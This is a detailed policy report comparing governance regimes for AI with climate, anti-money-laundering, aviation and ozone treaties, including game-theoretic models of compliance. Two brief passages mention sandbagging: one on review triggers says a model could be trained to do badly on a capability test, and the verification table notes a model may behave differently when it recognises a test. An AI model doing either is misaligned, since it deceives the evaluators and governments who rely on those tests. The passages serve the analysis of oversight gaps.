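The first stocktake ended in December 2023 at COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai. Governments called on each other to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems, the first time such a conference had agreed on this. They also called for tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and doubling the pace of energy efficiency improvements. The new national targets were due in February 2025, but fewer than 20 of about 195 members met the deadline.

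The stocktake therefore had a clearer effect on the agreed language than on what countries did. TimesLIVE's *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025) reports that scientists think national targets have reduced projected warming significantly, though not enough to hold it to 1.5°C. Solar panels also became much cheaper in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agreement. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that the UN Environment Programme still expects 2.8°C of warming this century.

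Even the wording on fossil fuels agreed in Dubai did not last. In 2025, COP30 left fossil fuels out of its main decision, and the Brazilian hosts put them in a side text. COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 with no overarching decision. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the main dispute was over whether to reaffirm the Dubai wording. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that refused a draft without it, while Russia and a group of Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit reference to phasing out fossil fuels. Sources in the Turkish presidency said instead that Saudi Arabia had accepted wording from earlier decisions and that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade.

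The conference still did a fair amount of routine work. Countries agreed on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, including rules for carbon markets and a new home for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt. But Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that the programme for cutting emissions ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected.

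Countries also failed to agree on a baseline for the promise they made the year before to triple adaptation finance by 2035, so nobody can check whether the funding has tripled.

The Paris cycle does not depend on an annual political text. The next conference is in Addis Ababa in November 2027, and the second stocktake ends in 2028. Ana Toni, the chief executive of COP30, said that carrying out what countries had already agreed "does not require consensus". A review conference on nuclear weapons has no comparable set of routine decisions to rely on when countries cannot agree on a final document.

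### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies, which deal only with non-military AI, will soon be up for renewal. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
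| Output | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | Discussion, and a summary by two co-chairs |
| Schedule | Updates to the Assembly up to twice a year | Every year for up to two days |
| Dates fixed so far | Members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 |
| Support | UN staff within existing resources; voluntary donations | The same |
| Continuation | The Assembly may decide at its 82nd session | The same |

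The resolution sets three-year terms for the Panel's members and provides for the Dialogue to meet "annually", with no final year. However, it names no meeting of the Dialogue after the one in New York in May 2027. It leaves the continuation of both bodies to the Assembly and does not state what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. Participants in a July 2026 policy discussion, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), contrasted a three-year remit for the Panel with a mandate for the Dialogue to meet only once more, in New York, but the resolution is less clear than that.

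The Panel could therefore outlast the Dialogue, where its members are to present their annual report. Their terms run until 2029. If the Assembly lets the Dialogue lapse before then, somebody will have to find another place for governments to hear the report.

Tanner and colleagues describe the New York meeting as coinciding with the review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that created both bodies. But the 82nd session doesn't open until September 2027, so the decision on renewal should come at least four months after the meeting. The co-chairs in New York are to hold consultations between governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, and this order has the advantage of letting the Assembly consider the result before it decides. Governments that want the Dialogue to negotiate Guterres's proposed framework could ask for that mandate as part of the renewal, while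 others could use the renewal decision to close the Dialogue.

The Panel presented its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Tanner and colleagues list three briefs planned before the next report, on the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. The last could be particularly useful in 2027, when the Assembly will be judging two such instruments of its own.

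### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The most developed self-reporting scheme for AI began with the G7. Its members adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and in March 2024 their ministers asked for a way to monitor how companies applied it. The OECD wrote a questionnaire, tested it that summer and launched it in February 2025.

Participation is voluntary and open to any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that follows the OECD's recommendation on AI. The original questionnaire, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment and security to labels for AI-generated content. Its questions include how the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development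 and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. The organisation confirms at the end that its answers are accurate.

The OECD's staff then check three things: whether the organisation comes from an eligible country, whether it has answered every question, and whether its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the full report and lists the organisation under the Hiroshima brand, which it describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

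An organisation can lose its listing if it goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more information, or acts in a way that contradicts its report. The last ground makes the scheme stronger than it first appears, but staff who do not examine the substance of reports are unlikely to find contradictions themselves and would probably have to rely on journalists or whistleblowers.

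*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The questionnaire had 39 questions and no page limit, and reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. These differences made it hard to compare companies, although allowing such comparisons was one of the scheme's aims.

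Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or results, and many did not separate current practices from plans. Some of the largest developers mainly linked to documents on their own websites. A company can change such a document at any time, so a reader next year may be unable to tell what it contained this year.

Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report helped companies clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their own policies. They recommend that reports also state which parts an outsider has audited, when, and what the audit found. This would add an outside check that the OECD wouldn't have to carry out. Participants seem wary of anything stronger. In an earlier study by University of Tokyo researchers, which Bogen and colleagues cite, companies objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports.

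On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of its AI reporting framework. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, covers AI agents, and is simpler for small firms to complete. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list of pledges, but they can report without pledging first. The OECD's next analysis will include reports filed by 1 September 2026.

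The update should bring in more reports and make them easier to compare, but the scheme still relies on self-reporting. G7 leaders also pay it less attention than they once did. Their texts from Évian, less than three weeks after the launch, did not mention the process. The OECD has kept the scheme going anyway, more than two years after the end of the presidency that began it, which is a fair sign of durability.

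### When capabilities double between reviews

The UN Panel's first report estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months.

| Time between reviews | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
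| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | About 380 times | About 33,000 times |

The last row shows why a five-year review cycle, like that of the nuclear or climate agreements, would suit AI poorly. It is not a forecast, because few trends of this kind continue unchanged for five years.

The evidence in an annual report is also older than its publication date suggests. If evidence collection stops six months before publication, the newest evidence is eighteen months old when the next report appears. Over eighteen months, task length would increase about 6-fold at the slower rate and 23-fold at the faster one.

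The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has led since the Bletchley summit, began with a one-year mandate. After the first full edition in January 2025, its writers decided that one publication a year could not keep pace with AI development. They issued two shorter "key updates", on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November, before the next full edition in February 2026.

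*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which predates the UN Panel, describes a trade-off between how quickly a report is written and how readily governments accept it. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. Independent scientists can write much faster, but governments then have less reason to accept their findings. The paper recommends both a slower UN report that governments help to write and a quick annual report by scientists on the risks of advanced AI.

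Both AI reports are now annual and written by independent experts. This gives policymakers more recent evidence, but no AI report has the political backing that the climate summaries get from governments' line-by-line approval.

AI systems that can complete longer tasks are not proportionally more dangerous, and many parts of an agreement hardly depend on task length. A confidential channel for whistleblowers may need a review every few years, while a list of dangerous capabilities, or the tests used to detect them, could be out of date within months. Governments could therefore leave the main text unchanged for several years and let a technical group revise the tests every six months, which would also keep political disputes out of most of the routine work.

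### Reviews that an event sets off

Even with meetings every six months, the next one can come too late if a model shows a dangerous new ability a week after the last. A *trigger* starts a review when a defined event happens, whatever the date. The twenty countries behind the UN statement of September 2026 proposed something like this for capability thresholds.

Governments have never used the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections, which may be because demanding one amounts to an accusation. A review trigger in an AI agreement would probably work better if it depended on a measurement. For example, an agreement might require the International Network's members to meet within 30 days if two of their institutes independently find that a model can carry out a specified type of cyberattack without help. No government would have to accuse another, and requiring findings from two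 institutes would reduce false alarms.

Such a trigger still depends on institutes having access to the model. A developer could avoid the meeting by keeping its strongest system from them or training it to do badly on the test. Governments might also argue over whether a result met the definition. Fixed review dates are therefore still necessary, because without them, if no meeting was called, members could not tell whether no result had met the definition or nobody had checked.

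The Hiroshima framework already allows limited review between annual reports. The OECD may ask an organisation for an additional report, and an organisation that fails to reply in time can lose its listing. The rules do not define when the OECD should ask. The OECD could decide in advance to ask after every serious incident or release of a much more capable model.

More frequent reporting takes everyone more time. If 50 organisations answered the original 39 questions once a year, the OECD would receive 1,950 answers. Quarterly reporting would raise that to 7,800, most of them probably unchanged, and the few important differences would be harder to find. Large developers can assign staff to this work, but Bogen and colleagues found that small firms often lacked the people and policy knowledge to take part. More frequent reporting might therefore leave the scheme with fewer, larger members.

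One way to limit the burden is to ask companies for a full report once a year and, between reports, only for updates on important changes, such as a new safety threshold, a failed test or the departure of the person responsible. A company with nothing to add could confirm that in one line. The confirmation would still be useful, because a company later found to have changed its safeguards could not claim that nobody had asked about changes.

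## What makes it costly to break an agreement

A company that files a false confirmation, or a government that secretly drops a promise to restrain its developers, risks little unless somebody can find out and penalize it. No court or regulator has authority over governments, so the most readily available penalty for a government is usually its partner's reaction.

### When restraint enforces itself

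In the one-shot game, each country did better by racing, whatever the other did. This can change if the two expect to face the same choice every year, because a country that races now may lead the other to race in later years.

Keep the earlier payoffs. Each country gets R = 3 a year if both restrain and P = 1 if both race, and a country that races alone gets T = 5, the temptation. Suppose each restrains until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1−δ), while racing brings T this year and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1−δ). Restraint is at least as good if

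R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With these numbers the threshold is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. Both countries can keep the agreement without outside enforcement if each values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

The discount factor depends on both a government's patience and the chance that the race will still be going. A government might value a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit today, but see a 40 percent chance that somebody will have won the race by then, which would leave its partner with nothing to threaten. Its discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is just high enough for it to keep the agreement.

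If the cheater collects 5 a year for k years before its partner notices, the same comparison gives δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), so the threshold for δ becomes 0.5^(1/k).

| Time before the partner reacts | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.71 |
| 4 years | 0.84 |

The government with a discount factor of 0.54 would honour the agreement if its partner could catch it within a year, but would cheat if detection took two. Slower detection gives a cheater more years of gains and delays the punishment, so the punishment matters less to it. To restore the threshold of 0.5 with a two-year delay, the yearly payoff from cheating would have to fall from 5 to about 3.7. Inspections that catch cheating sooner can therefore substitute for heavier penalties.

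Even above the threshold, both countries may race from the start if each expects the other to. The model assumes that nobody makes a false accusation, but in practice one misread satellite image could end cooperation forever. A more forgiving rule, such as racing for two years and then trying again, would limit that damage but deter less. Carrying out the threat also hurts the punisher, which gets 1 a year instead of 3, and a cheater may count on its partner wanting to resume cooperation.

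For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that payoffs stay the same each year, because a lead gained in secret might be impossible to catch up with. If that lead is worth 3 a year to the cheater even after its partner starts racing, the threshold rises to (5−3)/(5−3) = 1, and no government that discounts the future at all will keep the agreement.

### Ways to change the payoffs

*Retaliation in kind*, such as answering one tariff with another, suits trade but works poorly for AI safety. Answering one untested model with another adds to the danger and also harms countries that kept their promises.

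*Exclusion* takes a benefit away from the cheater. Suppose membership adds 1 a year to a member's payoff, and a cheater keeps this benefit until its partner notices. R rises to 4 and T to 6, while P stays at 1, so the threshold with a one-year delay falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Exclusion works only if members can withhold the benefit, as they can with chips or confidential warnings about cyberattacks, but not with a public safety report. The ozone treaty used exclusion by restricting trade with non-members.

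Money and technical help work best as incentives for governments that lack staff or equipment, and donors can stop paying if the work stops. But a rich country that cheats deliberately has little need for either. In a *market reaction*, banks, insurers or customers impose the penalty, so governments don't need to vote on it. This works only if those businesses and customers trust the assessment and care about the result.

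Governments need almost no resources to use reputation as a penalty for breaking an agreement, but it works only if later partners remember the breach. Mistral missed its Seoul deadline and still joined the Paris Call.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies mainly on market reaction and reputation. According to *Financial Action Task Force*, FATF's history of its first thirty years, the G7 created the body in 1989 to study money laundering, particularly by the drug trade, and set out measures against it. FATF has no founding treaty, and its recommendations are not binding. Lawfare describes it as a body of 65 people in Paris.

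FATF's members kept it on temporary mandates for thirty years. In 2004 they renewed its mandate for a record eight years, partly because they had added terrorist financing to its work in 2001 (BFSB, *FATF Renews Mandate*, 2004). Ministers made the mandate open-ended in April 2019 because, as FATF (2019) explained, the crimes it fights were enduring threats that needed sustained political commitment. The ministers also agreed to meet every two years (Italy's representation in Paris, *FATF Ministers give FATF an open-ended Mandate*), which preserved some of the political attention that renewals used to bring.

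FATF's main tool is a peer review called the mutual evaluation. Assessors compare a country's laws with FATF's recommendations and then visit the country. The government can comment on the draft report, and FATF's members discuss it before FATF publishes it. A country's evaluations come about ten years apart, so FATF follows up on serious weaknesses in between.

A country with serious weaknesses may go on the *grey list*, which means it has agreed to closer monitoring and an action plan with deadlines. The *blacklist* is for the worst cases. After the October 2026 meeting it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply extra checks to Myanmar. It has warned Myanmar that it will consider countermeasures if there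 is no further progress by February 2027.

Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole grey-list procedure in two years. FATF listed it in October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations and information sharing. In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and arranged a visit to see whether the reforms were working. It removed the country from the list on 30 October. *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that the country had by then improved access to information on who owns companies and increased prosecutions for money laundering.

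FATF took years to develop this system. According to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), early members could not even agree on a list of countries with good systems. In 2000 and 2001 FATF listed about two dozen jurisdictions as uncooperative, then suspended the process after the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund criticised it. Members redesigned the lists in 2007 and again in 2010.

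### Do the lists work?

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that blacklisting countries significantly increased the number of states with laws that make terrorist financing a crime. Morse attributes this to international banks moving money away from listed countries, which made it more expensive for governments to leave their laws unchanged. The list itself is not a sanction, but Morse said in a talk at UCLA that it leads to slower payments and higher charges.

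Case-Ruchala and Nance dispute the part about banks. They reran Morse's analysis of foreign bank liabilities, which include deposits, and found that missing data had reduced the listed countries in the sample from 47 to 10. When they dropped the control variables and used all 47, the link between listing and lower liabilities disappeared. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. But without the controls, their analysis cannot separate the effect of listing from other changes in a country's economy. It also would not detect short payment delays.

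This challenge concerns how the lists work and doesn't settle whether they changed national laws. A finance minister who expects banks to leave may push a bill through parliament even if the banks would have stayed. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary. They also cite earlier work in which Nance found that FATF had less impact when it emphasised enforcement over spreading knowledge. Listed governments have also agreed to action plans, so some of the new laws may result more from technical advice than from fear.

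Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that 84 percent of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries received a low effectiveness rating. Critics call this paper compliance, because a ministry can copy a model statute without training anyone to investigate a bank. The same could happen with AI safety frameworks.

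Poorer countries complain that a small membership writes the rules and that mostly developing countries have ended up on the grey list, though Monaco and Bulgaria were on it until October. FATF has responded by inviting Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica to its meetings as guests (FATF, 2025), but guests do not have a member's power over the rules. It has also agreed to tailor assessments for countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Powerful members undergo the same examination as other countries, and evaluations of the United States and Mexico were adopted in October 2026. However, no powerful member has faced countermeasures.

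### Aviation audits and US safety ratings

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes aviation standards and audits governments on whether they license pilots, inspect airlines and investigate accidents properly. It publishes the results and flags the most serious gaps, but individual countries impose the penalties.

The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the same standards. If it puts a country in Category 2, the country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States, and US airlines cannot put their own flight numbers on flights those airlines operate. Mexico dropped from Category 1 to Category 2 in May 2021 and returned to Category 1 in September 2023. During that time, Delta had to remove its flight numbers from flights that its partner Aeroméxico operated.

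An airline that loses routes has a strong reason to lobby its own government for more inspectors. This pressure does not always bring quick results. Thailand lost its top rating in December 2015 and did not regain it until April 2025. The pressure also depends on the size of the US market, and a Category 2 rating matters much less to a country whose airlines have no plans to fly there.

### The EU's fines and its voluntary code

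The European Union similarly ties market access to its AI rules. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

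Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to accompany these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, must show this some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Because the Act applies whether or not a company signs, signing the code benefits a company more than signing the Seoul commitments did. The experts could also write more detailed rules than legislators had, and a code takes less time to revise than a statute.

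Under the EU AI Act, a model developer with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined at most €600 million. If the Commission has a one-in-four chance of discovering a breach, the expected fine is at most €150 million, and a company that expects to gain more than that by releasing a model early may take the risk. An order to withdraw the model could hurt the company far more than the fine. But the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so a developer that uses a powerful system only internally, outside the EU, largely escapes these duties.

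Governments can also postpone legal duties. Tanner and colleagues note that in 2026 the EU deferred the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. The separate duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, but the deferral may encourage companies to lobby for further delays.

### Market access as a condition

Macron wants to apply the same pressure to the Paris Call by making acceptance of its principles a condition for access to markets. This would address the complaint of the French AI safety group CeSIA, which, like Martin-Bariteau, said that the Call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). If large markets adopted the condition together, a developer that stayed out would lose access to them as well as a place on the list of signatories.

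But France shares a single market with 26 other countries, so it cannot set such a condition alone. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the participant list for the November meeting included no official EU representative. The principles would also need rewriting. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes tangible results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as urgent, but a market regulator can only block a product that fails a defined test. Without such tests, companies could satisfy the condition by signing and changing nothing.

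The simplest route would be to put the Call's more specific promises, such as a standard format for test results, into the EU code. Canada, Norway and other signatories could then write similar rules for their own markets. One drawback for European users is that a developer might release its best models elsewhere first.

### Pax Silica, a club with benefits

The United States leads Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Political scientists call such a group a *club* when its members share benefits that they can deny to outsiders.

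Some of these benefits now have funding. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, Tanner and colleagues report. The plan is to build a system that confirms where chips and minerals came from and speeds them through customs, beginning with a trial in Panama. The Philippines has offered about 1,620 hectares for an industrial hub and expects to sign a framework agreement by the end of 2026, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Opponents say the project could displace farming and fishing communities, so the people it harms may not be the ones who benefit.

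On 15 November the United States and nine other participants, including India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The ten governments promised to protect sensitive technologies and proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

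These benefits could support an AI safety agreement, because members can withdraw a benefit like faster customs clearance. So far, however, Pax Silica rewards countries for being reliable suppliers and customers. Its working group on security and resilience might take up model testing, but a government could meet the coalition's current aims even if its developers tested nothing. Adding a safety condition later would be harder than including one at the start, because members would have to accept new duties in return for benefits they already had.

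### What outsiders can verify

Penalties deter a breach only if someone can detect it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares AI limits to a tax system, which needs a tax code, a way of collecting the money and audits. People ignore the code if nobody collects the tax and evade it if nobody audits them, and auditors need the code to check accounts against.

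AI agreements are weakest on the audits.

| Promise | What outsiders can check now | What they usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and what it promises | Whether staff follow it when a launch is late |
| Block dangerous requests | A released model's answers | Whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Test before release | The results of a government institute's own tests, if the company grants access | Whether the company runs a stronger model internally |
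| Stay below a training limit | The location and power supply of large data centres | What the chips inside are computing |

US government testers have gained some access to developers' models, but foreign governments have no right to the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues point out that this access is voluntary, that the order rules out mandatory licensing, and that it does not specify how the government should use the 30 days.

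A developer that broke a limit on training could therefore stay undetected until it released the model or an employee spoke out. In the repeated game, that delay might be a year or more. Al Ramiah and colleagues, most of them independent researchers and one from the campaign group PauseAI, want to shorten it by tracking advanced chips and building limits into the hardware. Chips are easier to count than dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready for use, and that a fixed limit on computing power would become outdated as developers learned to do more with the same amount.

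### Why governments may leave their leverage unused

Even after a breach is proven, somebody has to impose the penalty and accept the harm it does to them. The United States has the most leverage, since its companies design the leading AI chips and build many of the strongest models. If it restricted access to these, its companies would lose sales, the government would lose tax revenue, and customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. It also uses access to chips to bargain over trade and defence, and it is unlikely to cut off an ally for filing an incident report late if it needs that ally's military bases.

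The EU has a large market but depends heavily on American models, and a steep fine could lead the United States to retaliate. Punishment also raises the same volunteer's dilemma as drafting. Smaller countries may prefer to let the EU or the United States act, because they would share the benefit of better conduct without getting into the dispute.

FATF has the same difficulty. It has asked for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, two countries whose banks most of its members already avoided for other reasons. It can put other countries on the grey list because each member gives up very little by agreeing to a public warning.

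Governments could make it easier to act against a partner by agreeing on modest penalties in advance. Pax Silica's members, for example, could decide that a country loses fast customs clearance if its developers refuse an agreed safety audit, and regains it only by a vote. The country's friends would then have to argue openly for an exception, and no single government would have to propose the punishment.

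## How the Montreal Protocol joined owners, reviews and incentives

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1992, its members agreed on how to respond when a country breached it, with options ranging from helping the country to restricting its trade. By then the treaty also had a permanent office, scheduled scientific reviews and a fund for poorer countries. Its members have since phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Computer models cited by the International Science Council suggest that the treaty will prevent around two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

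### From no limits to a phase-out

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments responded in March 1985 with the Vienna Convention. The convention called for research, monitoring and data exchange but set no limits on the chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

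Governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. It could enter into force only after at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 had ratified it, so nobody had to start cutting while most of the large users stayed out. It entered into force in January 1989. The table gives the limits for rich countries on the main CFCs, as a share of their 1986 consumption.

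| Meeting | Limit |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | 100 percent from July 1989, 80 percent from July 1993, 50 percent from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 percent from 1994, zero from 1996 |

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer, and had to reach zero by 2010. Later meetings added other substances. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as replacements. HFCs do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Rich countries must cut them by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045.

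Governments went from no limits to an agreed phase-out in just over five years. This fits Chayes and Chayes's defence of weak first agreements better than Downs and colleagues' doubts about them.

### The offices, the data and the panels

The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi, part of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), serves both treaties. It prepares meetings, collects national data and circulates reports. The Protocol's members approved a trust fund budget of about $5.9 million for 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025), roughly four times the cost of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit. The Protocol's separate Multilateral Fund also pays for national ozone units and customs training in developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. These units give the Secretariat a contact in each of these governments.

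Every party must report its production, imports and exports of each substance within nine months of the end of the year. These figures are used to calculate its consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports, with each substance weighted by the damage it does. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) records that 170 of the 198 parties sent their 2024 data by the deadline and 194 had done so a month later. The meeting named the other four: Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and São Tomé and Príncipe. Because every party must report every year, a missing report is easy to notice, unlike a gap in the Paris Call's repository.

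The parties must also assess the limits at least every four years, using expert panels that report within a year. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer and another the effects of its loss. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, advises on whether a replacement exists for a given use and what switching would cost. Governments need technical as well as scientific advice because an atmospheric scientist can show that a chemical is dangerous but not whether a hospital can manage without it.

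### Tighter limits without a new treaty

The parties draw on the panels' findings when they change existing limits through a procedure called *adjustment*, set out in Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). The Secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before a meeting, where the parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision binds every party, even one that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice.

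Adding a new group of substances requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This is much slower than adjusting existing limits. Ten years after governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, 22 of the 198 parties had not ratified it, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported. The 1990 London meeting used both procedures. It tightened existing limits by adjustment and added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs by amendment.

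The parties have apparently never needed to vote. In July 2026 Megumi Seki, the head of the Secretariat, said a vote on a disputed committee would be the first under the Protocol. The voting rule probably helps anyway, because a government that objects alone knows the others could outvote it, unlike at a review conference on nuclear weapons.

### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

From 1990, parties to the Protocol had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They also drew up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, that they would stop importing from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the bans by meeting the Protocol's limits and submitting data to prove it.

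These trade bans do little harm to an outsider while most other countries are also outside. Once most countries have joined, an outsider loses most of its suppliers and customers. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join, which makes the choice look less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like a coordination problem.

The trade limits alone might have seemed unfair to poorer countries, which had caused little of the damage. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer countries' compliance. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new equipment anyway, and a CFC-free production line costs $3 million, the Fund can cover the extra $1 million. China and India, which had stayed out of the Protocol in the 1980s partly over money, joined in 1991 and 1992.

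The Protocol also gives rich countries a reason to keep paying. If a developing country cannot comply because it lacks the promised money or technology, it can notify the Secretariat. The other parties then cannot start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

Governments renew the Fund every three years based on an estimate by the technology panel. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. By June 2026, the Fund had allocated $4.5 billion. The record budget was $965 million, for 2024 to 2026, but only about $526 million of it was new contributions, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*. Most of the rest was left over from earlier years.

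In November 2026, at a meeting in Kigali, governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, with $360 million in new money and $335 million carried over. The panel had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported, so the budget covers roughly 41 to 57 percent of them. The United States and Australia had argued that the previous budget far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the amount carried over partly supports their argument. The next few years will test that argument, because developing countries must almost completely stop using hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an earlier generation of replacements, by 2030.

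### Help before penalties

An Implementation Committee examines possible breaches and recommends a response. The parties can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of a country's rights under the Protocol, including its right to trade in the substance concerned.

Mali reported that its HFC consumption in 2024 was more than four times its limit. It wanted to correct the baseline used to calculate that limit but had not sent the evidence. The parties asked for either that evidence or a plan with dates, and agreed that Mali should keep receiving assistance if it replied. This approach suits a government whose problem may be poor records.

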